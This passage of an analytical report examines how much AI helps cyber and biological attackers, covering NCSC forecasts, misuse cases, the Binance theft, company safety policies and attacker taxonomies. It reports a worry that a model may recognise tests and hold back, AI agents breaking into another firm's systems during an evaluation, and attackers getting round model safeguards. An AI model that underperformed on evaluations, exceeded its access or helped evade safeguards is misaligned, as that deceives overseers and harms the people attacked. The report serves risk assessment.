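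The NCSC expected AI to help novices less than other attackers in only one activity, moving through a network after breaking in. It thought this would continue to depend on human expertise. If it was right, that activity was the novices' bottleneck, and much better fraudulent emails would let them take over more accounts without getting much further into any organisation. The NCSC predicted almost the same outcome, that more devices and accounts would be compromised.

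The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called the use of AI in cyberattacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Study*.

### The 2025 forecast and the upper limit

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, seems to favour the opposite class of attacker. NCSC analysts concluded that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, because only they had the money, training data and expertise. Most other attackers would adapt commercial or freely available models.

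The two forecasts are compatible because the first is mainly about relative gain and the second is about the upper limit. Suppose AI increases the number of organisations a novice can break into from two in 100 to 20, and the number a state can break into from 70 to 90. The novice's reach has grown tenfold and the state's by less than a third, but only the state can get into the best-defended organisations. Someone who protects small businesses would worry about the novice, and someone who protects a defence ministry would worry about the state.

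The classes of attacker also affect one another. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would improve novices' abilities "from a low base". A novice's uplift then depends partly on what stronger attackers sell, and a test that only gives a beginner a chatbot would miss that part. Biology has no comparable market in ready-made attacks.

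The 2025 assessment also judged it unlikely that advanced attacks would run from start to finish without human help by 2027, so skilled people would still have to take part.

### What attackers had done by 2026

The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic, which can see what attackers ask its models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used AI to move through a network, which fits the low ratings in the 2024 forecast. But 67% had used it to develop malware, and requests for help with fraudulent messages became less common during the year, although the NCSC had expected AI to help mainly with deception. These figures count requests rather than successes. Requests for fraudulent messages may also have fallen because attackers turned to other chatbots,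 almost any of which can write a convincing email.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account for risk. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This suggests that weak attackers were doing some of the same things as strong ones. The correlation doesn't measure uplift, because the score also includes the harm an attacker caused or could have caused. The strongest attackers may be missing from the data altogether, because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out, they may choose models that no company monitors.

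Organised criminals have probably gained more than the "minimal" help with exploits that the NCSC predicted. In May 2026, Google found the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that has no fix yet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own errors probably spoiled it. The discovery came a few months after the two-year period covered by the NCSC's 2024 forecast, so it does not quite prove the rating wrong.

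The period covered by the 2025 forecast has not ended, but Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report casts more doubt on it. The NCSC had expected AI to help skilled attackers find zero-days if they could adapt models or build their own. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to search network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students were not novices, since one had interned at a security company, but they used a commercial model and did not have a state's private data.

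In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The 2024 forecast had put hacktivists in the weakest class of attackers, who would get only moderate help from AI with malware and exploits. This hacktivist may already have been a good programmer, and nobody knows how many of the 14 intrusions would have happened without AI.

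Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. In its cases, both used similar methods. A group that it links to Russian espionage had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and criminals used agents to go from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These cases are good evidence that weaker attackers can now do more, but much weaker evidence that they can do everything a leading state can, because using similar methods does not make them equally capable. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and acknowledges that they are not typical. None of the intrusions relied on an entirely new technique, and none of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

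The prediction about automation has held so far, though narrowly. Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data.

Officials have become more alarmed. In November 2026, Richard Horne, Cameron's successor, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" but had made it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on a vast scale. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of known flaws. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a much bigger change than the earlier phrase "evolutionary not revolutionary" had suggested. Old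 weaknesses would be exploited on a larger scale if AI mostly helped weaker attackers, but also if it let strong ones attack more targets, and one cannot tell which is happening from totals alone.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

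The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, relays Binance's account of the theft. In June, an employee downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the systems that hold customers' money. In September, they used a fake job interview to get a second engineer to download malicious code. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers, and nine days later they used this access to take the money.

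Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the attackers' own AI was unimportant. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of stolen passwords as classic methods. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks the attack was new because the attackers could use the victim's AI. The NCSC had warned in 2025 that AI connected to company systems would give attackers another way in.

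Others suspect that AI played a larger part. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts interviewed by Bloomberg think the hackers may have used AI to research targets and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this. Segal could be right even if the hackers did use AI, because an attacker can benefit from it without needing it. For example, a group that can already write a convincing job advertisement might use a model to write 50 of them.

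Segal's verdict that "none of it required a model" depends heavily on who the attacker was. US authorities also blame TraderTraitor for the theft of more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, so the group had experience with such thefts and was already very capable without AI. A less skilled attacker might well need a model to write the malicious code, keep up a conversation with an experienced engineer, or make sense of Binance's systems once inside, so the verdict would probably be false for that attacker.

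Even with an AI model, such an attacker would lack much of what the group had. The operation lasted more than four months and continued after Binance caught the first intrusion. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those were comparable attempts and the theft was the 58th, fewer than 2% succeeded, and an attacker willing to try only once would almost certainly have failed. AI could make repeated attempts easier, so the group's advantage in persistence may not last.

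The thieves also had to turn stolen cryptocurrency into money they could spend. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, describes about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 digital wallets, apparently automated and planned in advance. One researcher who tracks the group says it quickly hands its takings to Chinese money launderers, who bear the risk that someone will freeze the funds. A chatbot might explain laundering to an amateur, but it could not supply criminal partners who trust the amateur with billions of dollars. A less skilled attacker might therefore get more help from AI with the break-in than this group would, and still end up with much less money.

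After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He did not name an attacker. His remark may be true of hackers in general but explain little about the group the FBI blames. If so, he and Segal do not disagree.

### What does not carry over to biology

The hacktivist could fail against 28 organisations and still get into 14. Another criminal in Anthropic's report found one method that worked and tried it on about 30 AI companies in four days. Someone making a pathogen might need months for a single attempt.

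Suppose a hacker and a biological attacker each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, but the hacker can make 300 attempts and the biological attacker only two. The hacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the biological attacker has a 2% chance. If AI doubles the chance per attempt, the hacker's chance of at least one success rises only to 99.8%, while the biological attacker's rises to 4%. For the hacker, AI mainly increases the number of victims, from an average of three to six. Counting incidents is therefore a reasonable way to look for uplift in cyberattacks, but a doubling of the risk of biological attack could go unnoticed for decades.

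A second difference is that malware requires no physical production. An AI agent can write the code, run it and operate the victim's computer, so the user's lack of skill matters less. In a laboratory, somebody still has to carry out the instructions by hand or find an automated facility willing to do it. A hacktivist who performs like a professional with AI's help is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the same in a wet lab.

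Software also gives quick feedback. Programs often report errors within seconds, and attackers can practise on their own copy of a product. It may take days to learn that a biological experiment has failed, and the result may not show which step went wrong. In the earlier example of a laboratory task with 20 decisions, a novice whose advice was right 90% of the time had only a 12% chance of completing the task. If the novice could see each mistake at once and try each step up to three times, with independent errors, that chance would rise to about 98%.

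Attackers can rely less on feedback in a live attack, because a failed intrusion can alert the victim, as the first one did at Binance. Once a software company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it. Defenders can also sometimes limit the damage afterwards, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen.

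Some biological work, such as designing a protein or running specialised software, resembles hacking because it happens on a computer, where an agent can do the work and retry when a program fails. Evidence from cyberattacks is more relevant to this kind of work, so it applies more to a state programme or a skilled individual, who can use the resulting design, than to a novice who cannot yet make what was designed.

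## Why the attacker often goes unstated

The British cyber forecasts rated three classes of attacker separately. AI companies' safety policies, which largely determine how the companies test their models, are often vaguer about the attacker. Some describe a particular kind of person, some use a single word such as "terrorists", and some don't mention an attacker.

### Twelve companies' policies

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 21, 2026. The descriptions concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This table gives a selection.

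| Company | Attacker with CBRN weapons | Cyberattacker |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | Someone with a STEM education, or an expert with a PhD | Anyone from a low-skilled attacker to a well-resourced expert |
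| xAI | "terrorists" | Nobody |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | Nobody | Nobody |

Nine of the twelve policies describe an attacker for CBRN weapons, and seven do so for cyberattacks. Only Magic's policy specifies an attacker's training, time and money, and a tester could design an experiment from its description of an undergraduate. But its wording on CBRN weapons in effect covers both non-experts and experts, so it excludes nobody.

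Similar labels can cover different people. Amazon sorts these attackers by expertise and Google DeepMind by resources. An unemployed virologist working at home has expertise but little money, and so fits Google DeepMind's description but not Amazon's. A rich cult with no biologists fits Amazon's but not Google DeepMind's. None of the descriptions Zhang collected singles out insiders.

Several companies also promise that their tests will be realistic. Microsoft, for example, wants its testers to draw out a model's abilities with effort that reflects the resources available to attackers. Zhang objects that nobody can check this without knowing which attackers the company means. Leaving the attacker unstated matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't recall them afterward. Yet major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published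 almost nothing about the attackers they had in mind.

Seven of the twelve policies dated from February 2025 or earlier, before the Active Site trial began. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since the version Zhang used. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026.

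### Two thresholds for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower and a higher capability threshold for biological weapons. The OpenAI column below follows the April 2025 version of its framework, and the Anthropic column follows the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

| Threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | The model helps novices with a basic relevant technical background to create known threats | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree, to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon |
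| Higher | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without human intervention | The model lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

The lower thresholds describe nearly the same person, but the higher ones describe different attackers. OpenAI's expert is already trained and wants to do something new, while Anthropic's team lacks a specialist. A model that greatly helped experts but could not replace them might therefore cross OpenAI's higher threshold but not Anthropic's. The second half of OpenAI's higher threshold does not depend on anyone's skill, because the model would do the work.

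Anthropic has changed the attacker described in its higher threshold more than once. The version it introduced in March 2025 concerned moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang found that by April 2026 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and did not mention a state. In May, Anthropic revised it again to "better track the threat model of concern". A footnote now gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. This example fits the third of Righetti's five levels, whose budget range covers both Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa's state programme.

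In another footnote, Anthropic sets an unusual baseline by asking what the team would have needed if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Amazon's policy counts only help beyond what is publicly available now. If the baseline rises as new models are released, each company could say that its model adds little because its rivals' models are just as helpful, even as all of them become more dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it measures how much AI as a whole has helped since 2023 rather than how much one new model adds.

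The wording of a threshold largely determines the test. A threshold about people with basic training leads a company to recruit beginners. A threshold about replacing specialists leads it to compare specialists with other biologists who have the model, as Anthropic did in its crop disease exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates its biological tests by lower and higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that results got slightly worse on the lower-threshold tests and slightly better on the higher-threshold ones. Both changes are small, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may recognise tests and hold back. But if the changes are real, the model became a little less useful to novices and a little more useful to experts, while its official rating stayed the same.

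People can then treat the test result as a measure of the whole risk. Suppose a policy requires a company to find out whether its model helps novices, and the novices it tests gain nothing. The company can fairly conclude that the model does not help novices much. But if it announces that the model adds little biological risk, it no longer specifies the attacker, and a reader who fears trained scientists cannot tell that the test left them out.

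Assumptions about the attacker also shape decisions about how well to protect a model from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that security at its lower threshold did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a general method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Google DeepMind similarly argues in its policy that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal one. Both arguments are weaker if the thief and the user are different people, because a capable group could steal a model and publish it, and novices could then download it.

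### The attacker implied by a test

Test designers have to decide who takes part, how long participants have, what tools and budget they get, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Each decision involves an assumption about the attacker, even if nobody writes it down.

| Design choice | Attacker it implies |
|---|---|
| The model answers expert-written questions alone | Someone who asks as clearly as an expert and makes no mistakes in using the answer |
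| Beginners spend eight weeks in a fully stocked laboratory | A novice who already has equipment and materials but gives up after two months |
| Biologists with PhDs have 16 hours to write a plan | A skilled individual who spends two working days on it |
| A biologist works with an expert in language models | A small group that includes a skilled AI user |
| The model has 100 attempts and one success is enough | Someone who can afford 100 attempts and recognise the one that worked |
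| All safeguards are on | An ordinary customer |
| All safeguards are off | Someone who has bypassed them, stolen the model or downloaded an open one |

The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of participants. Zhang asks whether a score based on five attempts or on 100 better reflects an attacker's time and money. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A hacker can often run all 100 and see which one works. In biology, the attacker has to either know enough to pick out the right answer or test many answers in a laboratory. The same scoring rule can therefore imply a well-equipped research team in biology but only a fairly ordinary hacker in cybersecurity.

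SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of safeguards can matter. SecureBio tested one version of the model with no biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with the full protection that customers would get. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading the checks on DNA orders, so an attacker who had got past those filters would have met few refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. Versions with full protection had refused from the start, so testers who considered only ordinary customers would have missed the problem.

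Other tests imply an attacker through the kind of work they involve. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Good predictions would help a researcher choose what to test next, but would not help someone who cannot run the experiment very much. A second test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself. That ability would also matter to a less skilled attacker if they had an automated laboratory. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

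Even a risk threshold can contain an assumption about the attacker. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement in participants' scores as a sign of significant risk. Participants without the model scored 25%, so if 100% was the maximum, even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold improvement. Only a weaker group, scoring 20% or less without the model, could have improved fivefold. The actual improvement, about 2.5-fold, was half the threshold but took participants more than halfway to a perfect score.

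### Experts and early studies

Experts outside the companies often leave the attacker unstated too. One example comes from early in the debate, in about 2023, when 80,000 Hours interviewed experts about whether advances such as ChatGPT and AlphaFold had changed their priorities, and which measures against the risk looked promising.

| How the answer refers to attackers | Experts |
|---|---|
| Separates lone actors and terrorist groups from mostly state programmes | 7 |
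| Mentions bioterrorists, but only when describing past hype | 9 |
| Refers to "actors" in general, sometimes malicious ones | 1, 4, 6, 12 |
| Mentions no attacker | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 |

Readers can sometimes guess which attacker an expert had in mind. Expert 4 feared that AI would tell people what they needed to know to cause harm, which a weapons laboratory would already know. Expert 10 expected work such as designing new pathogens to take months or years instead of decades, which matters mainly to people who could build what they designed. A tally of opinions would list both experts as alarmed, but they seem to have been worried about different attackers.

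One reason experts left the attacker unstated is that they were asked about priorities, not attackers. Another is that some of the measures they recommended work against almost anyone. Expert 12, for example, wanted better preparation for biological incidents "of any origin", which doesn't require naming an attacker. Others recommended checks on DNA orders. The omission matters more there, because those checks do little to stop a government that can make its own DNA.

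*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in 2024, criticised the field for imprecise threat models and poorly documented studies. It compared four early tests of language models and gave at least a rough description of the participants' training for three of them. The fourth, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, had found "minor uplift", but the company had not specified how many people took part or what they knew. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the model had given minor help to beginners or to virologists, which would be very different findings.

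For its own remedy, the paper divided the danger by type of AI, into chatbots that provide information and tools that design biological molecules, and called for more precise accounts of how each could lead to harm. It mentioned attackers mostly in passing, as when it suggested that design tools were mainly a risk in the hands of states and sophisticated users. The lead author worked at the research arm of Cohere, whose safety policy, published in February 2025, is one of the three that don't describe an attacker.

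### Possible reasons for the silence

One possible reason is that the people who know about attackers and the people who know about models work in different places. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack classified intelligence about states and terrorists, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and suspicious users, and they say the result is a "dangerous silence". Anthropic cited its own lack of access to restricted information when it assessed the risk from state programmes. Still, it is conjecture that this gap explains the vague wording. A company needs no secret intelligence to write that it is worried about two biologists with $100,000. Companies also see some worrying users directly. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with the model could have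 supported biological weapons development.

It is also hard to imitate strong attackers. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company accepts that it may eventually face attackers more sophisticated than such methods can simulate. By October 2026 it had built an automated system to search for weaknesses, and reported meeting its goal of at least matching the outsiders' combined results. Although this evidence concerns attempts to bypass safeguards, the same difficulty probably affects uplift trials, because a company can recruit students and biologists but not a terrorist cell or a secret weapons laboratory. If so, novices may dominate the evidence on uplift partly because they are easy to recruit, though no company has given that as its reason.

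Companies also withhold details that might help an attacker. Zhang accepts that this can reduce the danger but notes that it makes tests harder to check and compare. Anthropic redacted parts of its August 2026 risk report, and its policy now requires it to disclose such redactions in general terms. But secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the attacker altogether. Magic's description of an undergraduate and Anthropic's of a team of recent graduates show that a company can publish an attacker's training and budget without publishing anything about how to make a weapon.

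Sometimes a study describes its participants, but the description gets lost when other people repeat the result. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and reported their gains separately. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reports one finding for both groups in its comparison of early tests, "No statistically significant uplift". The summary is accurate, but it omits that the estimated gain in accuracy was more than three times as large for the biologists as for the students.

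Demonstrations can also leave the attacker unstated. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, later one of Righetti's reviewers, took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. The ingredients inside could have caused a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. He was a scientist and a former UN weapons inspector, so the demonstration was better evidence about someone like him than about a novice, who might not have known whether the recipe was right. These examples show that a summary can omit the attacker, but not how often this happens.

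Specialists may also take their own idea of the attacker for granted and see no need to explain it. A virologist might think of colleagues and students, a terrorism scholar of the groups in the historical record, and an intelligence analyst of foreign governments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found little cross-citation between AI safety research and the older literature on biological risk, which is evidence that the fields work separately. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours interviews complained that people from technology had long underestimated how hard it is to misuse biology, and wanted specialists in AI, biosecurity and security to discuss the risk together. Beyond this evidence of separation, the explanation is conjecture, because no source here compares the attackers that each profession imagines.

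Vague wording may also suit the companies. If a policy names an undergraduate with three months and $1 million, an outsider could run that test and announce that the model had failed, but nobody can run such a test if the policy says only "terrorists". There is no direct evidence that any company chose its words for this reason, and Anthropic's recent changes are some evidence against it, since the footnotes to its higher threshold make that threshold easier to check.

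A company sometimes has a good reason to say less about the attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company placed its Astra model in its highest category for cybersecurity in September 2026. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. This description does not specify an attacker. When a model does more of the work, its user's skill matters less, so describing that skill is less informative. It would still help to know who could get access to the model and what they might want to attack.

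There may even be no human attacker, a case that no profile of a malicious user would cover. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during an evaluation.

### Experts who name the attacker and still disagree

Naming the attacker would not end the disagreement. Righetti's reviewers all considered the same lone attackers and small groups, but their estimates varied widely because they disagreed about how willing such people are to attack and how much AI would help them.

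In a smaller example from the 80,000 Hours interviews, Expert 7 thought chatbots would help lone actors and terrorist groups as the internet had, "only on steroids". Expert 5 didn't specify an attacker, but dismissed the idea that people could learn difficult laboratory work from a language model, which suggests an attacker without laboratory training. The two experts were probably thinking of similar attackers but reached opposite conclusions.

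Experts who use the same word may still mean different attackers. Righetti's non-experts include biology graduates with a year of laboratory work, who have already learned some of what the Active Site participants spent eight weeks trying to learn. Two experts could therefore disagree about how much AI helps "novices" and each be right about the attacker they have in mind.

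## How to describe the attacker before judging uplift

Calling an attacker a "novice" leaves out their money, equipment, colleagues and patience, any of which can determine whether AI helps. After surveying company policies, Zhang proposed that evaluators describe every attacker using the same six attributes before they design a test.

### Six attributes

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
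|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds systems around models | Alters a model's weights | Extends what anyone can do with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and solves problems independently | Complete mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few, sharing all the work | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people with set roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
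| Operational infrastructure | What the public can get | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, permanent facilities | (no fifth level) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

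Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot faces the company's safeguards, while someone who can alter a model's weights can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Prior domain knowledge means knowledge of the field of the attack, such as virology or hacking. Infrastructure is what the attacker can already use, and financial capacity determines what else they could buy.

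Zhang based the financial levels on what past attacks cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fall in the lowest two levels. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the third level, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million, which puts it in the fifth.

One of Zhang's two completed profiles is a "Radicalized Graduate Researcher", a microbiologist who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for several months. Zhang rates this person level 3 for knowledge, level 4 for time, level 2 for infrastructure and technical sophistication, and level 1 for organisation and money. Such a person already knows much of what a chatbot could explain, which a description such as "moderately capable" would not show. Zhang therefore suggests testing whether a model helps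 with planning and logistics, with PhD biologists as participants instead of second-year undergraduates.

The attributes describe attackers' capabilities, so they leave out motives. Zhang mentions the researcher's ideological commitment in the accompanying text, but has no level for it. Only part of a level covers insider access. A student with a key to a university laboratory and a technician who handles dangerous agents every day both have "privileged" infrastructure, although the technician may already have the material that the student would find hardest to get.

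### Other schemes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of attacker to help AI companies decide how well to protect their models from theft.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
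| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

By definition, each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it. This makes attackers easy to rank, but leaves no good place for one who is strong in some capacities and weak in others. Zhang's graduate researcher has the money of level 1, the time of level 3 and privileged access to a laboratory. Insiders don't fit either, because they have far less money and expertise than the crime syndicates that share their level. RAND explains that it grouped the two because a company needs about the same investment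 to defend against either. That makes sense for planning a security budget but not for estimating uplift, because an insider and a syndicate need help with different things.

The levels don't include intent, although RAND asked the experts who scored each method of theft to consider whether an attacker would accept its costs and risks. The levels also measure expertise mainly in information security. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* could therefore reuse them for AI-assisted hacking, but they don't show whether a level 2 attacker is a virologist or has no laboratory experience. RAND advises readers to adapt the levels to the threats they worry about.

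*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI companies should report their chemical and biological tests. It requires them to state the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would enable it. The sample statement describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, trying to make a known dangerous agent. It also states the assumed bottleneck, which is that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups. Zhang's profiles omit the bottleneck, but readers need it to see why a test of laboratory advice would be relevant.

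The sample omits how long the group would keep trying, what facilities it has, how well it uses AI and whether any member has insider access. Intent is implied, because the group is already making the attempt. The rule requires less detail than the sample gives, and a company could arguably satisfy the part about the attacker by writing "terrorists".

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides each risk into deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The cyber analysis lists different kinds of attacker under "threat source", while the biological analysis lists them under "environment" and uses "threat source" for what the attacker does, such as acquiring a known agent or modifying one. Neither analysis lists insiders separately or estimates how many people want to attack.

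Unlike the other schemes, the biological analysis links particular AI abilities to particular attackers, using hypotheses that Rose and colleagues published in 2024. They expected expert-level scientific reasoning to give considerable uplift to skilled individuals and groups but only moderate uplift to novices. They expected help with laboratory problems to give significant uplift to novices, skilled individuals and groups with tens of researchers, but only moderate uplift to groups with hundreds. These are experts' guesses, and Shanghai AI Lab's results cannot confirm them because it tested the models with automated questions instead of people.

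*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth dimension, society's resilience. Resilience affects estimates of harm because the same attacker could do more damage in a country with weak disease surveillance.

### Two opposed claims

Suppose a sceptic says that language models do not help attackers, and a worried expert says that they make attacks much more likely. The sceptic is thinking of a terrorist group, while the expert is thinking of a trained individual. The table gives Zhang's attributes for both attackers and for a novice, whom the sceptic and the expert will both consider afterwards. The last three rows are additions to the taxonomy.

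| | Sceptic's terrorist group | Worried expert's individual | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 4 (has recruited specialists) | 3 (trained in a neighbouring field) | 2 |
| Organisational capacity | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Financial capacity | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Time horizon | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Intent | Leaders undecided | Committed | Committed |
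| Access from inside | None | A laboratory, but no dangerous agents | None |
| Bottleneck | Choosing the weapon and staying hidden | One unfamiliar technique | A sound plan and hands-on skill |

Suppose an AI system gives anyone at least a 50% chance of completing the scientific work. It doesn't help the group, whose specialists already have an 80% chance. The group has only a 1% chance of choosing such a weapon, staying hidden and holding together, so its overall chance is 0.8% with or without AI. The individual has a 10% chance of succeeding at the unfamiliar technique and a 60% chance of getting past everything else. AI raises the chance of succeeding at the technique to 50%, so the individual's overall chance rises from 6% to 30%.

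Each expert's claim is therefore true of the attacker that expert has in mind. For the same system, the sceptic sees no uplift and the worried expert sees a fivefold increase.

Filling in the attributes also shows what each claim depends on. If the terrorist group had no specialists and only a 10% chance of succeeding at the science, AI would raise its overall chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the sceptic could no longer say that AI doesn't help. The worried expert's claim depends on how many committed individuals exist, which none of the six attributes covers. A fivefold increase in one such individual's chance of success makes attacks in general much more likely only if there are enough of these individuals.

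### The same novice for both

Suppose both experts consider the novice in the last column, who resembles a single member of STREAM's sample group. They agree that the novice has a 5% chance of finding a sound plan without AI and an 80% chance with it. But they take opposite sides in the dispute over tacit knowledge. The sceptic thinks 2% of novices with a sound plan could carry it out by hand, and the worried expert thinks 40% could.

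| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 0.1% | 2% |
| Success with AI | 1.6% | 32% |
| Relative gain | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Added chance of success | 1.5 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Novices who try | One every ten years | Three a year |
| Added successes | One in about 670 years | Nine in ten years |

The two experts now agree exactly on the relative gain, so the sceptic can no longer claim that language models do not help attackers. Yet their estimates of added successes differ by a factor of 600. Their different assumptions about hands-on skill account for a factor of 20, and those about the number of willing novices account for a factor of 30.

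A laboratory trial could narrow the first difference but not the second. Researchers could give every participant a correct plan and count how many complete the work, which would remove the model's advice as a factor.

Some evidence suggests that real experts differ in this way. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine security specialists estimated AI's effect on a single attack scenario, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what attackers at its three weaker levels could do than about those at the top two, so specifying the attacker may reduce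 disagreement less when the attacker is a state.

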